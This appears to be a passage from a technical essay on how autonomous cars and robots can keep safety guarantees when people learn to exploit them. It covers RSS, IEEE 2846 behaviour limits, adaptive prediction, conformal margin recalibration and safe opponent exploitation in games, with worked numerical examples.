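RSS treats two cars as in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. When a driver in the next lane starts to move across, the cars are usually too close lengthwise already, so that driver must stop moving across. The car keeping to its lane has done nothing wrong, but if the other driver carries on, that car must brake or steer to avoid a crash, provided it can do so without causing another one. It must also get back to a safe distance.

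A driver who knows this can cut in and count on the car to make room. Another RSS rule, "right of way is given, not taken", gives drivers the same advantage at junctions. A car following this rule would give way to Riley Rojas whenever she left it enough room to stop.

With the braking limits above, a car doing 50 km/h needs to be 23 metres behind another car at the same speed. Even if the car cutting in is doing 52 km/h and the car behind is doing 45, the safe distance is 16 metres. The median cut-in gap ahead of the Waymos was 7.58 metres, so a car with these settings would have to drop back after a typical cut-in.

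On an open road, this causes little delay. If a five-metre car cuts in and settles 20 metres behind the previous leader, the car behind loses 25 metres, or 1.25 seconds at 20 m/s. Twenty such cut-ins would add 25 seconds to a journey. The delay is much longer where the car has to wait for people to leave a gap, as at the busy crossing described earlier. Long following distances might also attract more cut-ins. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving would block traffic, but they have no data on whether it invites exploitation.

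RSS recovers some progress by letting a car without priority merge if the car with priority has room to stop. The merge's safety then depends on the other driver braking in time.

RSS also guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash. It lets the car assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay there, so the car can pass at normal speed. Someone who has learned to trust driverless cars might step out too late for the car to stop. The car would then hit them without having broken any rule, so the crash wouldn't contradict the theorem.

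### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

An industry standard, IEEE 2846, lists the aspects of other people's movement for which designers have to consider limits in a set of common situations, such as a leading car's braking or a pedestrian's speed. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

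This definition makes the limits depend partly on how people usually behave. IEEE's overview gives the example of whether a driver passing a pedestrian would expect a sudden sideways jump into the road. Most drivers wouldn't, because pedestrians rarely do that. If pedestrians learned that driverless cars always stop, some might start doing it, and the old limit would be out of date.

The limit chosen can vary widely. The studies that IEEE reviewed report maximum pedestrian speeds from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for a jaywalker running across a junction. A car that allowed for the higher figure would have to assume that anyone within 12 metres could be in front of it a second later.

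Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, derived the limits from ordinary traffic. They analysed almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen and set each limit at the highest value observed. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the leading vehicle never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². A car that relied on that limit and could itself brake at 4 m/s² would need a gap of only about 1.5 metres at 50 km/h. A driver in front who braked hard on purpose would cause a crash.

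IEEE's working group says the standard doesn't guarantee that the overall system is safe in all scenarios. The group has since published a guide to choosing the limits and completed an amendment to the standard. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, add that cars that meet the standard may not be safe with one another. Testing each car against the same reference doesn't solve this, which they illustrate with points on a plane. If two points are safe together only when they are at most 1 kilometre apart, two points can each be safe with a reference point midway between them but be 2 kilometres apart, and so unsafe together.

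Li and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a new car has to be safe with every car that could pass the test against the reference. This would protect a car against future designs from other companies, but human drivers don't have to pass any such test.

### Widening predictions when people surprise the system

A system can also use a behaviour model while the model predicts well and become more cautious when it doesn't. Fisac and colleagues' drone does this with the quantal response parameter λ. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of λ. Whenever the person moves, the drone multiplies each probability by how likely that move was under that λ, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the moves fit the model badly, low values of λ become more probable and the predicted paths spread out.

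In a simplified example, λ has only two possible values. If λ is 0, the person is equally likely to walk straight on or turn. If λ is 5, they walk straight on 99.3% of the time. The drone starts by treating both values as equally likely, so it predicts a 25% chance of a turn. After the person has taken eight steps straight ahead, the predicted chance of a turn is 0.9%. That is below the drone's 1% limit for collisions, so the drone may fly through the space beside the person. If the person then turns, the predicted chance of another turn rises to 12% and the drone keeps its distance again.

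The drone reacts quickly, but only after the first turn. Someone who wanted to hit it could walk straight for eight steps and turn on the ninth. In Fisac and colleagues' example, the drone flies at up to 0.25 m/s and people walk at about 1 m/s, so the drone couldn't get away.

Fisac and colleagues also let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. This gives some protection. If the probabilities moved 5% of the way back before each prediction in the example, the predicted chance of a turn would never fall below 1.9%. The drone would then always have to leave room for a turn, however predictably the person had walked.

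Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone almost always kept a safe distance. It also arrived sooner than versions with a fixed high or low λ. But the drone was simulated and the walks were recorded, so nobody could react to it, and the model itself assumes that people don't.

The 1% limit applies to each moment of a flight, not to the whole flight. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1%, the combined risk would be nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues consider it unrealistic to treat the risks as independent, but acknowledge that their own approximation is optimistic. They rely on the drone to replan as the risk becomes clearer.

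*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses faster hardware for this kind of calculation. That can shorten the delay after a surprise, but the system still can't adjust until the surprise has happened. The system must keep enough distance to survive one unexpected move if it is to be safe against someone who behaves normally until the last moment, and this again requires a worst-case limit.

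### Leaving room for the reaction to a new plan

The conformal margins in the previous section failed because people reacted to the car's new behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues designed a method that allows for this reaction before it happens:

1. The engineer chooses a starting margin large enough for any plan the car might use, and computes the best plan that keeps this margin.
2. The car carries out the plan many times, and the engineer records how far people stray from their predicted paths.
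3. The engineer uses these distances to calculate q, the margin that would have been enough. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90%, q is the 939th smallest distance, which allows for an unlucky sample.
4. The engineer adds an allowance for how far people's paths could shift in response to the next plan.
5. The car switches to the new plan, and the process repeats from step 2.

The allowance comes from a sensitivity bound:

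shift in people's paths ≤ β × change in the car's controls

The change in the car's controls depends in turn on how much the margin changes. Let κ be the most that people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. If the current margin is r, the new margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

When q is smaller than r, the smallest margin that satisfies this is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

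In the drone simulation, the first margin was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The formula gives a new margin of 3.82 metres, which is the measured 1.31 plus an allowance of 2.51. By the fifth round, the margin had shrunk to about 1 metre. If q is larger than r, the new margin is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which is larger than q.

In the simulation with a pedestrian, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres. The pedestrian stayed within it at least 90% of the time in every round, whereas with the simpler methods that rate had fallen to nearly zero. The car had to take a less direct route than it could with the fixed margins of about 0.54 metres, but those margins had no valid guarantee.

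Each round's guarantee holds with 95% confidence. Over 20 rounds, the 5% chances of a bad sample could add up to 100%, so an engineer who wanted every round to be safe would need a stricter setting. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' proof that the margin converges also requires κ to be below 1/3. The drones' margin converged with a κ of 0.6, which the proof doesn't cover.

The sensitivity bound can also become too loose to use, because it includes a sum that grows with the length of the encounter. Over 50 time steps, the sum is 50 if a small difference in someone's position stays the same size, but 1,164 if the difference grows by 10% per step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let engineers estimate the sensitivity from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on how people have reacted so far.

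### Waiting for the margin to settle

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but they don't add an allowance for the next reaction. They start with no margin and, in each round, adjust it most of the way towards the newly measured one, which prevents sudden changes. They stop when the margin has almost stopped changing. Their guarantee applies only at that point, so it doesn't cover the car during the earlier rounds.

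The process provably converges if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next margin. The table shows the results for three simulated vehicles.

| Method | Positions outside the margin (target 10%) | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Margin recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Margin recalibrated and predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

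Recalibration fixed most of the error, and also retraining the predictor gave the best results. With two vehicles, Binny and Dixit raised the share of successful runs from 90.5% to about 97%, because the recalibrated margins were smaller and caused fewer deadlocks. But the margins can drift after passing the stopping test, as they did in the three-vehicle simulation without retraining.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend sensitivity bounds to teams of robots. Each type of robot has its own margin, and the requirement can allow some failures, for example by requiring only that at least four of five robots track a target accurately. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so five robots on 100 missions don't provide 500 independent measurements. The paper therefore reduces each mission to one score per type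 of robot.

The engineers can work out how strongly each of their robots reacts to a new margin because the robots cooperate and run software the engineers wrote, but they can't do this for a stranger at a junction.

### Why learning breaks the sensitivity bound

Someone deciding whether to exploit a car may react abruptly to a tiny change in its behaviour. In the stop-sign game, a driver who knows the odds waits if the car yields 83% of the time and goes if it yields 84% of the time. That change can shift the driver's path by the width of a junction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' bound limits the shift in each individual path, so it would have to be very large to cover this driver.

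If drivers follow quantal response, the share who go rises gradually, even though each driver either goes or waits. Binny and Dixit's condition concerns the distribution of paths, so it can hold even when individual decisions are abrupt, as long as the shares change smoothly.

Neither approach models people who change their behaviour while the car stays the same. A pedestrian who has seen a car stop 50 times may step out in front of it the next time, even though its plan hasn't changed. The sensitivity bound gives an allowance of zero here because the car's controls haven't changed. At the stable point, Binny and Dixit's car also keeps the same margin and assumes people will go on behaving as they do.

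Recalibration can correct for people's learning only after it happens. If a popular video teaches 20% of pedestrians to exploit the car in a week, a 90% guarantee can fall to 70% before the next correction. To add an allowance for learning, an engineer would need to know how fast people learn, which these simulations don't show.

People could also tamper with the measurements by deliberately straying far from their predicted paths. With 1,000 runs, q is the 939th smallest distance, so the 61 largest don't affect it. But if people did this in 62 of the runs, q would be one of their distances. About 6% of the people the car met could therefore make it give everyone extra room.

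### Risking only what opponents have given away

A system that repeatedly competes with the same opponent can limit its total loss rather than its risk in each encounter. Such a limit matters because a plan that works well against imperfect opponents can do badly against a perfect one. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) found that some plans designed for quantal opponents, who choose better actions more often but still make mistakes, were highly exploitable in zero-sum games.

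Sandholm, who named the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem, worked on a solution with Sam Ganzfried. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), earlier work had conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, the average payoff a player can secure against anyone. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a player can exploit an opponent without that risk by tracking "gifts", the amounts the opponent has lost through mistakes.

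In an invented example, a defender guards either A or B. The attacker can choose A, B or an empty shed. The table shows the defender's payoffs, and the attacker's are the opposite.

| | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on the shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Guard B** | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the defender guards A and B half the time each, an attack on either gives the defender −1/2 on average, which is the value of the game. If the attacker makes the mistake of attacking the shed, the defender gets 0, a gift of 1/2 above that value.

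The defender keeps a budget, which starts at zero. In each round, it can use any plan whose worst average payoff is below −1/2 by no more than the budget. If the plan's average payoff against the actual attack is above −1/2, the defender adds the difference to the budget. If it is below −1/2, the defender subtracts the difference.

Suppose the attacker chooses the shed first. The budget is now 1/2, so the defender can guard A all the time in the next round. If the attacker chooses A, the defender gets 0 and the budget grows to 1. If the attacker chooses B, the defender gets −1 and the budget returns to zero. The defender's total over the two rounds is then −1, the same as equal guarding would have secured, so an attacker who chose the shed to mislead the defender has only regained what it gave up in the first round.

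The budget must count average payoffs, not gains from a lucky outcome. Suppose the defender guards at random in the first round and the attacker chooses A. If the defender happened to be at A and treated this as a gift, it would risk 1/2 in the second round, and an attacker who anticipated this could choose B. If the defender had been at B, it would guard both targets equally again. Its average total would be −1.25, below the −1 it could have secured.

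The method can't exploit every habit. Without the shed, an attacker who chose A every time would never give the defender a gift, because equal guarding gets −1/2 against any choice. So the defender would have to keep guarding both targets equally, even after seeing that the attacker never chose B.

One solution is to let the system risk a small amount without waiting for gifts. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) sets a floor that every plan must respect, including plans used only to learn about the opponent:

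worst-case payoff ≥ guaranteed payoff − ρ

where ρ is now the amount the system is willing to risk. It can start exploiting at once, but if it risks ρ in every round, it could lose up to 100ρ over 100 rounds. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates the worst-case loss of each plan exactly before using it, which is possible only in games small enough for a computer to solve.

### Why the budget doesn't work as well in traffic

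Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee is for zero-sum games, where the value of the game is a sensible target. When both sides can gain from cooperating, a player who protects only the maximin payoff may miss most of the benefit. The automated buying system from earlier secures 30 per ordinary order by paying on delivery. The supplier can't give it a gift that way, so the system's budget stays at zero and it never prepays. It earns 870, but could earn 2,030 by trusting an honest supplier.

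With a starting budget of 30, the system can prepay the first order. Each delivery adds 40 to the budget, which reaches 390 after nine orders. Prepaying the big order would risk 600, so the system can prepay it with a probability of at most 65%. It now earns 1,750 on average from an honest supplier and 840 from one who cheats on the last order. The system that relied on its estimate of the supplier's reliability earned only 630 from the same cheat. The budget protects the system well against cheating but costs it 280 when the supplier is honest.

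*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes another approach for games that aren't zero-sum or have more than two players. The approach assumes that each opponent plays a best response with a given probability and otherwise does whatever is worst for the system. If a model of the opponent is available, it can replace the worst-case behaviour. But the designer must choose the probability, and an opponent can make it wrong by adapting.

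The budget doesn't help the car at the stop sign. The car's maximin strategy is to wait, which always earns 0, so the budget never grows and the car waits every time. A starting budget would let the car go first occasionally, but only by treating time saved on other trips as compensation for a possible crash. A firm can accept a lost payment if its average is good, but a pedestrian who gets hurt doesn't benefit from the car's earlier gains.
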